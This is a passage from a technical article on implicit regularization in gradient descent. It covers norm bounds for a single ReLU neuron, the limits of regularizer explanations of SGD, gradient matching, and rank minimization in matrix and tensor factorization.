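Their result is weaker for more ordinary activations, namely all differentiable ones that are positive and strictly increasing, such as softplus, ln(1 + eᶻ). In the two-parameter model aσ(wx), training from (w₀, a₀) can reach the same endpoint, (w₀, −a₀), on many one-example datasets. The zero-loss curves of these datasets pass through that point in different directions. If a smooth R is minimized there along each curve, its derivative is zero in all those directions, so its gradient is zero. The gradient is also zero at the starting point, because training stays there on any dataset that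 the point already fits. A strongly convex function has only one point with zero gradient, so R cannot be strongly convex. Zhang and colleagues extended this conclusion to two-layer networks of any width, but they did not rule out every nonconstant R for these networks.

### Other losses and other data

The theorems of Vardi and Shamir apply to the square loss, but the margin result given earlier covers ReLU networks without bias terms trained with the logistic loss. Part of the difference is that the weights grow without limit under the logistic loss, so a leftover of fixed size, like the −0.21 in the three-example dataset, would affect their direction less and less. For regression with nonlinear networks, Vardi concluded in 2022 that theorists did not understand even extremely simple models.

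The proof also requires R to work for datasets with inputs in every orientation, so an R can still exist for a restricted class of datasets. As Vardi recounts, Boursier and colleagues proved that if the inputs are perpendicular to one another, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks reaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest parameter norm, under certain conditions on the initial weights. For a single neuron, perpendicular inputs help because fitting one example does not change the neuron's response to another, so an example with a target of 0 never affects the weights. In the three-example dataset, the neuron became active on the third example only because fitting the second raised w₂.

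A data-dependent R also remains possible. Since the solutions are the same for g = 1, 2 and 5, such an R would have to use information about the third input beyond the constraint that input places on the solutions. Zhang and colleagues left open which data-dependent functions would be informative, and whether this dependence helps networks generalize.

The other option is an approximate regularizer, like the Euclidean norm under the factor-of-two bound mentioned earlier. Lai and colleagues call the three-example dataset a stylized counterexample and study random inputs with many more dimensions than examples. Such inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other. If the coordinates are independent with variance 1, the distance between the trained weights and the minimum-norm solution is, with high probability, on the order of √(n/d) for n examples in d dimensions. Their guarantee requires d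 to be at least on the order of n². It allows negative targets, for which a single ReLU neuron's best output is 0.

The distance estimate is both an upper and a lower bound, so training usually misses the minimum-norm solution on such data. The norm therefore fails as an exact description on random data as well as on the three-example dataset, though Lai and colleagues did not show that every other function also fails on random data.

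## Is an approximate regularizer enough to explain generalization?

An exact regularizer would predict which zero-loss solution training reaches, but no function of the weights can do this for a single ReLU neuron. Explaining generalization, meaning a trained model's success on examples it has not seen, requires less. Many guarantees about new examples require only that the weights be fairly small, so a regularizer that is correct up to a constant factor may be enough.

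### At most twice the shortest length

Vardi and Shamir proved such a result for the same neuron. If gradient flow starts at w = 0 and converges to a zero-loss solution, the Euclidean norm of that solution is at most twice the minimum among all zero-loss solutions. The theorem covers ReLU and every other non-decreasing activation σ.

The proof follows the distance from w to some zero-loss solution z. Since z fits the data, each target yᵢ equals σ(z·xᵢ), and gradient flow gives

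d/dt ½‖w − z‖² = −Σ(σ(w·xᵢ) − σ(z·xᵢ)) σ′(w·xᵢ) (w·xᵢ − z·xᵢ).

Because σ never decreases, the first and last factors cannot have opposite signs, and the slope σ′ cannot be negative. Every term in the sum is therefore zero or positive, so w never moves away from z. The distance starts at ‖z‖, and the triangle inequality gives

‖w(∞)‖ ≤ ‖w(∞) − z‖ + ‖z‖ ≤ 2‖z‖.

Choosing the shortest z proves the theorem.

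On the three-example dataset, whose shortest solution has length 5.10, the theorem allows lengths up to 10.2. The proof gives a tighter limit because it applies to every zero-loss solution. If g > 0 and training ends at (5, −1, s), taking z = (5, −1, 1) shows that s is at least −4.2, and z = (5, −1, −1000) shows that it is at most about 0.01, so the final length is at most 6.6. The actual value of s is between about −0.23 and 0.

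The loss of precision matters if we want to predict the neuron's output on a particular input. For the input (0, 0, −1), the neuron outputs −s when s is negative, so the argument allows any output from 0 to 4.2.

### From a short neuron to a guarantee

The factor of two matters much less for average error. Suppose some unknown neuron u, with length at most B, generated all the targets. Then u fits every training set, and training always ends at a neuron no longer than 2B. This limit does not depend on the training data, so the standard theory for linear models of bounded length applies. ReLU does not weaken the result, because it never increases the difference between two numbers.

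If no input is longer than X, the theory bounds the gap between the mean absolute error on new examples and on n training examples. For neurons of length at most 2B, the largest gap, averaged over training sets, is no more than

2(2B)X/√n = 4BX/√n.

The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With B = X = 1 and 10,000 examples, it is 0.04. If training always found the shortest solution, it would be 0.02. Using an approximate regularizer instead of an exact one therefore doubles the bound, as losing three quarters of the data would.

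The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives a bound that shrinks like 1/n for the exact least-norm solution of a linear model. This bound is nearly identical to the one for the Perceptron, an early algorithm for linear classification.

The guarantee for the ReLU neuron requires that training reach zero loss and that a neuron with small norm be able to fit the data. The proof also assumes a single neuron. With several, the error on an example depends on all of them, so the terms in the sum can be negative and the distance to a solution can grow.

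### How close is training on high-dimensional data?

In a March 2026 analysis, Lai and colleagues give a sharper estimate for random high-dimensional inputs. The targets can be arbitrary as long as their sizes stay between two positive limits.

Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The number of dimensions d must meet the n² requirement given earlier, with a larger multiple if the targets vary widely in size. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, smaller "effective" dimensions replace d.
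- The starting weights must be small and give a positive output on every training example.
- The step size must be within a constant factor of 1 divided by the typical squared length of an input.

Under these conditions, the neuron stays active on the positive-target examples for the rest of training after the first step. That step pushes the neuron's pre-activation on each negative-target example below zero, and later steps do not raise it back above zero because the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The rest of training is therefore linear regression on the positive-target examples alone, starting from the weights the first step produced.

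The first step adds a multiple of each negative-target example's input to the weights, and later steps don't remove it, as happened with the third example in the three-example dataset. These leftover terms largely determine the distance to the shortest solution, so the earlier estimate of √(n/d) becomes √(n₋/d), where n₋ is the number of negative targets. If all the targets are positive, training reaches the shortest solution exactly.

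Lai and colleagues describe the trained and shortest solutions as very close, which is true in absolute terms. But the shortest solution is itself very short in high dimensions, so the gap can be large relative to its length. Suppose there are 100 exactly perpendicular inputs with squared length 10,000, half with target 1 and half with target −1, and training starts near zero with a step size of 1/20,000. The shortest solution then has length 0.071, and the trained weights lie 0.035 away from it, about half its length. Raising the dimension shrinks both lengths in the same proportion. Smaller steps would reduce the gap, but the theorem does not cover them.

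The trained weights in this example are only 12% longer than the shortest solution, so the norm is a good approximate regularizer, but it does not explain generalization. The weights have length 0.079 and the inputs have length 100, so the bound on the gap between training and test error is 2 × 0.079 × 100/√100 ≈ 1.6, while always predicting 0 gives an error of only 1. No bound that holds for arbitrary targets could be much lower, since the targets might be coin flips. A norm close to the minimum helps explain generalization only if the minimum is small compared with the norm needed to fit n random targets.

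Lai and colleagues also studied a model that subtracts one neuron's output from another's, so that it can fit both positive and negative targets. Each neuron learns the targets of its own sign, and the distance estimates have the same form. Since every dataset has targets of at least one sign, at least one neuron always fails to reach its least-norm weights.

Requiring positive starting outputs is restrictive. With a random start, some positive-target examples begin inactive, and in the paper's simulations they stayed inactive, so training never reached the best fit. For more than two neurons, the results require a special start in which different groups of neurons are active on different examples.

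### When a small norm guarantees nothing

For a ReLU neuron, a bound on the norm is enough to explain generalization because the prediction depends on the weights only through w·x. Dauber and colleagues asked whether regularizers can explain generalization in stochastic convex optimization, a broader setting where each example z defines a convex loss f(w; z) and the aim is a small expected loss over all possible examples.

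Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one step on each of n examples and returns the average of the weights from all steps. If the best weights have length at most B and no loss has a slope above ρ, then with a suitable step size the expected loss exceeds the best possible by at most Bρ/√n on average. This bound holds in any number of dimensions. SGD therefore provably generalizes, and the open question was whether a regularizer explains why.

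A small norm alone is not enough to explain generalization. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, recount an example by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. Each data point is a string of random bits, and the loss of a weight vector w is the sum of wₖ² over the positions k where the bit is 1. With 10 data points and 10,000 positions, about ten positions have the bit 0 in every data point. Setting the weight to 1 at one of these positions and to 0 elsewhere gives a vector of length 1 with no training loss but an expected loss of ½. The best choice, w = 0, has an expected loss of 0. A squared-norm penalty would select w = 0 here, so some regularizer more selective than a limit on length could still have explained generalization.

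### A regularizer that is the same for every problem

Dauber and colleagues first ruled out a single regularizer for all problems. They used losses of the form

f(w) = ½ min over v in A of (w − v)ᵀΣ(w − v),

where A is a set of points in the plane and Σ is a matrix that defines a distance. Let A be the half-line of points (a, 1) with a ≥ 0, and let Σ have rows (1, ½) and (½, 1). Every point of A has zero loss, and (0, 1) is the shortest.

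The point of A nearest the origin is also (0, 1) in the distance defined by Σ. The downhill direction there is Σ(0, 1) = (½, 1), so w moves right and up. When w reaches about (0.19, 0.62), the nearest point of A starts to move right, and after that the downhill direction is straight up. With very small steps, w ends at about (0.19, 1). If Σ is the identity matrix and A is the whole horizontal line, w moves straight up to (0, 1). The losses in these two cases produce the tie described earlier.

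To obtain more ties, Dauber and colleagues cut the half-line off at a point (θ, 1). For any θ up to 0.025, training ends at that point. Rotations spread the ties in every direction, as they do for the ReLU neuron. For every R that meets the earlier basic conditions, there is a loss on which SGD misses the minimum of R by a fixed amount.

We can learn little about generalization from this construction. Each problem contains only one loss function, so the training loss equals the expected loss, and any solution that fits the data is also perfect on new examples. The construction also does not rule out a regularizer chosen separately for each problem.

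### A regularizer that may depend on the distribution

The other construction allows R to depend on the distribution of examples, but not on the particular sample. Dauber and colleagues divide the weights into roughly as many pairs as there are examples. Each example pushes one randomly chosen pair in one of two directions, decided by a coin flip. Either push moves the pair to a region where both possible losses are flat.

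Many pairs are pushed exactly once, so the final weights depend on a long series of coin flips, and redrawing the flips makes training end at a different point. With a step size on the order of 1/√n, the two endpoints stay a fixed distance apart however large n is, and they have the same training loss. By the earlier halfway argument, with probability at least 0.1, SGD returns weights that do not even approximately minimize a strongly convex R.

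For other regularizers, the argument treats the possible endpoints as the corners of a cube with one dimension for each pair. Any regularizer R ranks these corners. The coin flips pick the corner SGD reaches at random, so at least half the time, at least half of all corners have a value of R no higher than that corner's. Dauber and colleagues built on a result by Feldman to show that, for any half of the corners, there is a distribution of convex losses under which that half is likely enough to contain a corner that fits all the training examples but does badly on new ones. A low training loss and a low R therefore don't guarantee in general that SGD's output will do well on new examples.

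The words "some distribution" weaken this conclusion. In the problem that SGD was actually solving, the coin flips that R cannot predict do not affect performance, because corners that differ only in their flips have the same expected loss. Dauber and colleagues accept that the right R might single out good solutions on a specific problem. But they claim that R would then work only because of other facts about that problem, whereas the norm bound for a ReLU neuron holds for every distribution of bounded inputs.

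The result also requires the number of weights to be at least comparable to the number of examples. When there are many more examples than weights, the training loss is close to the expected loss everywhere in the unit ball, so staying inside the ball is enough to explain generalization.

### Are these problems too artificial?

Vardi and Shamir describe the problems as "specially crafted" and contrast them with their own result, which concerns an ordinary neural network model. The objection is fair, because no practical loss function splits its weights into separate pairs and goes flat after one step. In follow-up work, Amir and colleagues proved that gradient descent on the full training set can need on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps to come within ε of the best expected loss, whereas SGD needs about 1/ε². Adding a squared-norm penalty does not remove the difference. But their proof is no more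 realistic, because it uses more than 2ⁿ⁺⁵ dimensions for n training examples, which is over 10³¹ for 100 examples.

Another follow-up, *SGD* (2021), proves that for every regularizer there is a convex problem on which minimizing the training loss plus that regularizer fails to learn. It concludes that implicit regularization cannot explain SGD's success. The problem may differ for each regularizer, but the paper also gives one problem, in a more general setting, on which SGD outperforms every regularizer.

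These results refute the claim that a regularizer must be at work wherever SGD generalizes, since one counterexample is enough, however artificial. Having more weights than examples is also normal for neural networks. But because the counterexamples are artificial, they give little reason to doubt a norm-based explanation for a particular architecture. The ReLU neuron has no exact regularizer either, yet the norm still explains why it generalizes on targets that a neuron with a small norm can fit.

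### Estimating a regularizer from a trained network

For large networks, neither kind of theorem is available. Rudoler and colleagues therefore tried to measure the regularizer. Their method, gradient matching, assumes that the trained weights θ̂ minimize the training loss L plus an unknown penalty R. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel:

∇L(θ̂) + ∇R(θ̂) = 0.

A researcher can compute ∇L(θ̂) directly, then choose a family of penalties with adjustable coefficients. The researcher then finds the coefficients that bring the sum of ∇L(θ̂) and the penalty's gradient at θ̂ as close to zero as possible.

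In the earlier regression example, with input (1, 2) and output 5, the weights after three steps of size 0.1 are (0.875, 1.75) and the model predicts 4.375, so −∇L is (0.625, 1.25). This is 5/7 times the weights, which is the gradient of the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² with λ = 5/7. Stopping after three steps therefore gives the same weights as adding that penalty and training to convergence.

Theory predicts the same number. In a direction where the loss has curvature s, stopping after t steps of size η is equivalent to a penalty with coefficient

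s/((1 − ηs)⁻ᵗ − 1).

Here s = 5, so the coefficient is 5/(2³ − 1) = 5/7. After ten steps it is about 0.005. In the earlier ten-coefficient regression, Rudoler and colleagues also fitted a single λ at successive times, and its decay closely matched the theory. As another check, they trained ReLU networks with known penalties on the absolute and squared weights. The method recovered medium-strength penalties accurately but did worse with strong ones, which push so many weights close to zero that the two penalties become hard to tell apart.

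To measure the fit, they use

R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖²/‖∇L‖²,

which is 1 if the gradients cancel exactly and 0 if the fitted penalty is no better than none.

More than one penalty can get a perfect score. In the regression example, 0.625(|w₁| + 2|w₂|) also has the gradient (0.625, 1.25) at the trained weights, so it scores 1 as well. But training with this penalty need not lead back to those weights, because every pair of nonnegative weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 4.375 minimizes the new objective, including (4.375, 0). The score compares gradients only at the trained weights, so it gives no information about the penalty elsewhere or about whether the same penalty would work on another dataset.

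Rudoler and colleagues therefore recommend a stronger test, which is to retrain with the fitted penalty in place of the feature under study. They applied it to dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training. In earlier theory for linear models, dropout resembled a penalty on the squared weights that adapts to the data. The team trained 480 networks on handwritten digits and fitted a plain squared-norm penalty to each. In narrower networks, the fitted coefficient rose sharply at high dropout rates, as one might expect, but the fit was poor.

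Retraining confirmed that the penalty was not a substitute. For ten networks with a dropout rate of 0.3, the results were as follows.

| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, fitted penalty | 97.85% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |

The fitted coefficients were around 10⁻⁹, so the penalty had almost no effect. All these networks classified every training example correctly, so training accuracy could not have revealed the difference.

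Gradient matching also cannot detect that plain gradient descent favors some zero-loss solutions over others. If training in the regression example continues to (1, 2), the loss gradient there is zero, so the fitted λ is also zero, even though gradient descent has found the shortest of infinitely many solutions.

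## Does gradient descent minimize rank instead?

For matrix factorization, the main alternative to minimizing a norm is minimizing rank. In the experiments described earlier, training often lowered the effective rank while raising the norm. Other rules could produce the same pattern, so it doesn't prove that training minimizes rank. Stronger evidence comes from following the singular values of the product matrix during training.

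### Large singular values grow faster

Arora and colleagues derived an equation for each singular value under gradient flow from a balanced start. Let σᵣ be the r-th singular value of the product matrix W, and let uᵣ and vᵣ be its singular vectors, the unit vectors for which Wvᵣ = σᵣuᵣ. With N factors,

dσᵣ/dt = N · σᵣ^(2 − 2/N) · gᵣ, where gᵣ = −uᵣᵀ∇ℓ(W)vᵣ.

gᵣ is the rate at which the loss would fall if σᵣ alone increased. For a given W, gᵣ does not depend on the number of factors. Depth matters only through N · σᵣ^(2 − 2/N), which is 1 for a single matrix, 2σᵣ for two factors and 3σᵣ^(4/3) for three.

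This term arises because a change in one factor affects W only after multiplication by the other N − 1 factors. In a balanced factorization, each of those scales the r-th direction by σᵣ^(1/N). Computing the factor's gradient also multiplies by these N − 1 factors, so each of the N factors contributes σᵣ^(2(N−1)/N).

Suppose two singular values start at 0.001, and g is always twice as large for the first as for the second. With two factors and a suitable unit of time, they grow as 0.001·exp(2t) and 0.001·exp(t). The first reaches 1 when exp(2t) = 1,000, and the second is then 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03. The table lists the second value at that moment for other depths and starting sizes.

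| Number of factors | Both start at 10⁻³ | Both start at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.0000078 |
| 4 | 0.0038 | 0.0000040 |

Without factorization, the second value is half the first, however small the start. With two factors, the start would have to be about 0.00004 to produce the gap that three factors produce from 0.001. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that smaller starting weights strengthened the low-rank tendency of two factors but had no visible effect on three. They suggested that two factors might match three, but only from starting weights far smaller than people normally use.

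In real training, the ratio between the two values of g changes, but it stays constant if there is only one measurement and the singular vectors have stopped turning. Arora and colleagues solved this case and found that with three or more factors, the slower-growing singular value approaches a ceiling however large the faster one becomes. In the example with three factors and a starting value of 0.001, the ceiling is 0.008.

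They also tracked the singular values while training on 2,000 entries of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 and on 10,000 film ratings. The values stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, and the change was more abrupt with three factors than with two.

The equation also implies that, with two or more factors, gradient flow from a full-rank start never lowers the exact rank. "Low rank" can only mean that some singular values become very small, or zero in the limit of long training or a tiny start. This is because the exponent 2 − 2/N is at least 1, so a shrinking singular value slows down at least in proportion to its size. It can decay exponentially but cannot reach zero in finite time, which is why the determinant in Razin and Cohen's proof never changes sign.

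### Greedy low-rank learning

The simplest case to follow from start to finish is a symmetric target with no negative eigenvalues and every entry known. Let X = UUᵀ start at α times the identity. If the target has an eigenvalue μ, the matching eigenvalue σ of X follows

dσ/dt = 2σ(μ − σ).

Each eigenvalue of X starts at α, grows like exp(2μt) while it is small, and then levels off at μ, the corresponding eigenvalue of the target. It reaches μ/2 at time ln(μ/α − 1)/(2μ), so the eigenvalues with larger μ approach their limits sooner. If the target has eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1 and α is 0.0001, the halfway times are about 0.58, 1.08 and 4.61. For most of the time between 1.08 and 4.61, X is close to the best rank-2 approximation of the target.

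*Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* argues that training proceeds in similar stages when entries are missing. Near X = 0 the gradient is almost constant, so U grows fastest along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient. If U starts tiny, X is therefore almost rank 1 by the time it is noticeably large, and nearly every starting direction leads to the same path. X then moves among nearly rank-1 matrices until it approaches a stationary point, where the gradient with respect to U is zero. Training ends if the matrix at that point fits the data. Otherwise, the negative gradient there has a positive eigenvalue, and a tiny remnant of the starting weights begins to grow along the corresponding eigenvector. X becomes nearly rank 2, and the process repeats.

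The paper calls the idealized version of this process greedy low-rank learning. The algorithm starts with a single small column and runs gradient descent until it converges. If the loss is still above its minimum, the algorithm adds another small column along the top eigenvector of the negative gradient and continues.

The proof is most complete for the first stage. As the initial weights shrink to zero, the path of gradient flow converges to that of the algorithm if the top eigenvalue at X = 0 is positive and unique and the initial weights keep a component along its eigenvector. If the first stage stays bounded and ends at a solution, training from tiny initial weights also ends there. For later stages, the theorem assumes that training approaches each stationary point in a suitable way. In an experiment on a 20-by-20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries known, the distance between the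 two paths shrank towards zero as the initial weights became smaller.

Training does not normally get stuck between stages. When U is square, every stationary point that isn't a global minimum has a direction in which the loss curves downward, and gradient flow from a random start ends at such a point with probability zero.

### A counterexample to the nuclear norm conjecture

Because the first stage involves only matrices of rank 1, one can refute the nuclear norm conjecture with a problem whose rank-1 solution has a large norm. The counterexample in the paper is a symmetric 4-by-4 matrix with these known entries:

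| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | ? | ? | 1 | 100 |
| Row 2 | ? | ? | 100 | ? |
| Row 3 | 1 | 100 | ? | ? |
| Row 4 | 100 | ? | ? | ? |

For a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues, the nuclear norm is the sum of the diagonal entries, and the i-th and j-th diagonal entries add up to at least twice the size of the entry in row i and column j. Each of the two known 100s above the diagonal therefore requires two diagonal entries that add up to at least 200, so no solution has a nuclear norm below 400. Putting 100 in every diagonal position and 1 in the other gaps gives a solution of rank 2 with exactly this norm.

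Training from a tiny start instead ends at vvᵀ with v = (1, 100, 1, 100), which has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. The top eigenvector at X = 0 is proportional to (1, 0.995, 1, 0.995), and a single column that starts in this direction keeps the form (p, q, p, q). Fitting the known entries requires p² = 1 and pq = 100, and the only other stationary point is zero, so the column grows to v. The first-stage theorem then implies that the full factorization ends at the same matrix. This limit exists and fits the data, as the conjecture assumes, so the conjecture is false.

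The conjecture concerns the limit as the starting weights shrink to zero, and in this example they must be extremely small to approximate that limit. The two largest eigenvalues at X = 0 are about 100.5 and 99.5, so the corresponding directions grow at almost the same rate. When the first has grown from 10⁻⁵ to 1, the second has reached 0.89. For the second to be only 0.01 at that point, training would have to start from about 10⁻²⁰⁰. A run with ordinary starting weights may therefore end at a different solution from the one reached in the limit.

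Rank does not fully determine the result either, even where training finds the lowest rank. For any nonzero a, the vector (a, 100a, 1/a, 100/a) also gives a rank-1 solution. Training reaches the solution with a = 1, which has the smallest nuclear norm of these.

### Rising rank can end at the smallest norm

A process can raise rank in steps without minimizing it, so the stepwise rise does not show that gradient descent minimizes rank. *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) studies mirror flow on symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, using a quadratic loss without a penalty term and the potential Tr(X ln X − X), where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. When X starts at ε times the identity and ε is tiny, its rank increases in steps.

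The mirror flow theorem given earlier tells us where this process ends. If it converges to a zero-loss solution, that solution minimizes the Bregman divergence from the start, which up to a constant is

ln(1/ε) · Tr(X) + Tr(X ln X − X).

As ε shrinks, the first term dominates, so the solution approaches the one with the smallest nuclear norm. On the 4-by-4 problem, this mirror flow would approach the solution with nuclear norm 400, whereas matrix factorization approaches the one with 20,002. Diagonal linear networks with a small initialization similarly reach the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm, even though their coefficients become active at separate times.

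A plot of singular values appearing one after another is therefore weak evidence that training minimizes rank. One also has to check which solution training reaches. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien stress that their mirror flow is not equivalent to matrix factorization. In their simulations, the two could differ in the intermediate matrices and in the order and timing of the steps. They also warn against extrapolating from diagonal networks to matrix factorization.

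### Quasi-norms and effective rank

Schatten quasi-norms with p below 1 might seem a good compromise, since they behave more like rank as p falls. They do describe factorization with explicit weight decay. Suppose we add the penalty (λ/N)Σ‖Wⱼ‖² to the loss, using the Frobenius norm of each of the N factors. As Kamber and Parhi (2026) explain in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, minimizing the total is equivalent to penalizing the product matrix by

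λ Σσᵣ^(2/N).

The exponent p is 1 for two factors, 2/3 for three and 1/2 for four, so with weight decay, depth does lower p. Such a penalty can also lower the exact rank. For example, with a fully known target, a loss equal to the sum of squared errors, and λ = 1, the best solution sets the target's singular values below 0.5 to zero for two factors, and those below about 0.88 for three.

Without the penalty, lowering p does not help with Razin and Cohen's problem, where x is the missing entry. The two singular values of a solution multiply to 1, so we can write them as eˢ and e⁻ˢ. The sum of their p-th powers is then

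eᵖˢ + e⁻ᵖˢ,

which is smallest at s = 0, where x = 0, for every positive p. Reducing p makes the curve flatter but does not move its minimum. At x = 0 the sum is always 2, while at x = 100 it is 2.22 for p = 0.1 and 2.002 for p = 0.01. In the limit it equals the rank, which is 2 for every solution. So the quasi-norms favor the wrong solution, and the exact rank favors none.

Effective rank favors the large values of x that training moves towards when it starts from a positive determinant. But Razin and Cohen used it to measure the outcome of training, and it has several defects as an objective. In their problem, a larger x always lowers effective rank further, so no solution minimizes it. In the 4-by-4 problem, all the rank-1 solutions have an effective rank of exactly 1, so minimizing it would not select one of them. Training also doesn't steadily reduce effective rank. When training starts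 from a small multiple of the identity, effective rank begins at its maximum, falls towards 1 as the first singular value outgrows the others, and rises again as the second one grows.

Results about effective rank may also depend on the formula used to define it. Some researchers define it as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value. For a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 99 of 0.01, this gives 1.99, while the entropy formula gives 19.7.

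### Connected and disconnected data

A greedy search can also miss the lowest rank, because each stage starts where the previous one ended. Razin and Cohen note that finding the lowest-rank solution is computationally hard in the worst case, so they describe gradient descent only as a local search for low rank.

Bai and colleagues found that gradient descent did not minimize rank when completing the 3-by-3 matrix with rows (1, ?, 3), (?, 5, ?) and (3, ?, 9). The matrix has infinitely many completions of rank 1, but training from a small initialization first fitted the four corners, then the 5, and ended at rank 2.

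This happens because each entry of the product depends on one row of the first factor and one column of the second. The corner entries involve only rows and columns 1 and 3, while the 5 involves only row 2 and column 2. Training therefore splits into two independent problems. A rank-1 solution would require the weights for row 2 to point in the same direction as those for row 1, but no known entry produces a gradient that would align them.

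As the starting weights shrank, the solutions became symmetric, with rows (1, x, 3), (x, 5, 3x) and (3, 3x, 9). Every such matrix with x² ≤ 5 has a nuclear norm of 15, which is the minimum. The completion with x = √5 has rank 1, so it minimizes both rank and nuclear norm, but training did not reach it. The value of x depended on the random starting weights. Greedy low-rank learning always gives x = 0, so it does not describe training on this problem. Its theorem for later stages assumes that each stationary point is a local minimum among matrices of the same or lower rank, and the stationary point where only the corner entries fit is not such a minimum.

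Bai and colleagues call the known entries connected if one can get from any of them to any other by moving along rows and columns, stopping only at known entries. They tested every pattern of known entries in a 3-by-3 matrix and random patterns in 4-by-4 matrices of rank 1 to 3. With connected entries, training consistently found the lowest possible rank. With disconnected entries, it generally found neither the lowest rank nor the smallest nuclear norm. However, it did find the smallest nuclear norm when the known entries formed separate blocks with no gaps inside them, as in the example above.

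Three similar matrices show the different outcomes. The first two are the ones described earlier.

| Rows of the matrix | Known entries | Training reaches |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (6, ?, 5) | Connected | Lowest rank |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, 4, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Two complete blocks | Smallest nuclear norm |
| (1, 2, ?), (3, ?, ?), (?, ?, 5) | Two blocks, one with a gap | Neither |

All three cases can be explained if training drives each connected block toward low rank but does not align the blocks with one another. In the last matrix, the upper-left block is the 2-by-2 completion problem used earlier, whose rank-1 completion does not have the smallest nuclear norm. The separate 5 adds a second significant singular value, even though the whole matrix has a rank-1 completion.

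The size of the starting weights still matters when the entries are connected. In a 4-by-4 matrix with one missing entry, the rank was 3 only if that entry was filled in with 1.2. Large starting weights almost always led to rank 4, and the fourth singular value approached zero only as the starting weights were made smaller.

The team also tried to recover 100 random 10-by-10 matrices of rank 1 from 19 entries each. The errors were small for two connected patterns of entries and much larger for a disconnected one. The larger errors are weak evidence about gradient descent, because disconnected entries do not determine a unique rank-1 matrix. One can always rescale the blocks relative to each other.

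Only the nuclear norm half of this account has been fully proved. Bai and colleagues proved that if the known entries form separate complete blocks, and the solutions approach a zero-loss limit as the initialization shrinks, that limit has the smallest nuclear norm. This goes beyond the special case proved in 2017 because the measurements need not commute. Their theorem on minimum rank assumes that training reaches the best fit at each rank along the way, which is most of what needs proving. The theorem doesn't require connected data, so the evidence linking connectivity to low rank comes from experiments with small matrices. The connected case probably covers most practical uses, though, since real rating tables tend to be connected through popular films.

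### Does the low-rank phase survive noise?

Real measurements contain errors, and adding random errors to a low-rank matrix usually gives it full rank. In *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, Wang and Chou (2026) studied how such errors affect the stages of training. They assumed that every entry of a symmetric target is known up to an added symmetric noise matrix E, and that each factor starts at the same small multiple of the identity. They measured effective rank as the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value.

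They proved that under suitable conditions there is still an interval during training when the effective rank of the product is close to that of the best rank-L approximation of the noise-free target. Noise adds at most

2L‖E‖/λ₁

to the difference, where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of the noise and λ₁ is the largest eigenvalue of the target. If the eigenvalues are 10, 5 and 1, the rank-2 approximation has an effective rank of 1.5. Noise of size 0.5 then adds at most 0.2 to the error.

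Noise also changes when the interval begins and ends. If noise raised the third eigenvalue in the earlier calculation from 1 to 1.5, that eigenvalue would be halfway to its final value at time 3.2 instead of 4.6, which would shorten the rank-2 phase. In Wang and Chou's simulations with 20-by-20 matrices, stronger noise ended this phase earlier. Their bound on the shift becomes useless when the noise is almost as large as the next eigenvalue to appear.

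The phases also depend on the step size. With eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, they were clearly visible at a step size of 0.005 but disappeared at 0.1. Wang and Chou point out that the larger step violates the conditions of their theorem. Those conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so violating them does not by itself explain the change. The phases probably disappear because the largest eigenvalue repeatedly overshoots its target at the larger step size, and the swings die down slowly.

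These results concern a temporary phase of training. When every entry is known, at most one matrix fits them all, so there are no multiple zero-loss solutions for gradient descent to select among. Stopping during the low-rank phase can filter out much of the noise, but continued training fits the noise as well. The same happens in matrix completion when there are many noisy entries. A low-rank matrix usually cannot fit them all exactly, so greedy low-rank learning keeps raising the rank until the matrix does.

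## Which other measures have been proposed, and do they reach nonlinear networks?

The results on rank so far concern linear networks, where a single matrix represents the whole network. A nonlinear network has no such matrix, so testing whether gradient descent minimizes rank requires a new definition of rank. One option is to represent the network's function as a tensor, an array that can have more than two axes, and use the tensor's rank. Another is to use the ranks of the network's weight matrices.

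### Tensor rank

The order of a tensor is its number of axes, so a matrix has order 2. An outer product of N vectors is a tensor of order N in which each entry is a product of N numbers, one from each vector. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of outer products that add up to it.

Any function of N discrete inputs can be written as a tensor of order N. For example, three black-or-white pixels have eight possible settings, so a function of them is a 2-by-2-by-2 tensor with one entry for each setting. A function of a 100-by-100 black-and-white image is a tensor of order 10,000. The training examples provide the known entries, and learning means filling in the rest.

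Tensor factorization writes the tensor as

W = Σᵣ wᵣ¹ ⊗ wᵣ² ⊗ … ⊗ wᵣᴺ,

where ⊗ is the outer product, and runs gradient descent on the vectors. This is a neural network with one hidden layer. For each input, hidden unit r looks up a number in one of its vectors. It then multiplies its N numbers together, and the network adds up the results from all the units. The multiplication makes the network nonlinear, as ReLU does in ordinary networks. Tensor rank is the smallest number of hidden units that can compute the function.

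Functions of low tensor rank can be far from linear. For example, a function of three pixels that is 1 if the number of black pixels is even and −1 if it is odd has rank 1, because it is a product of three factors, one per pixel, each equal to 1 for white and −1 for black. A function that is 1 when all three pixels match and 0 otherwise has rank 2, because it is the sum of two such products, one for all black and one for all white.

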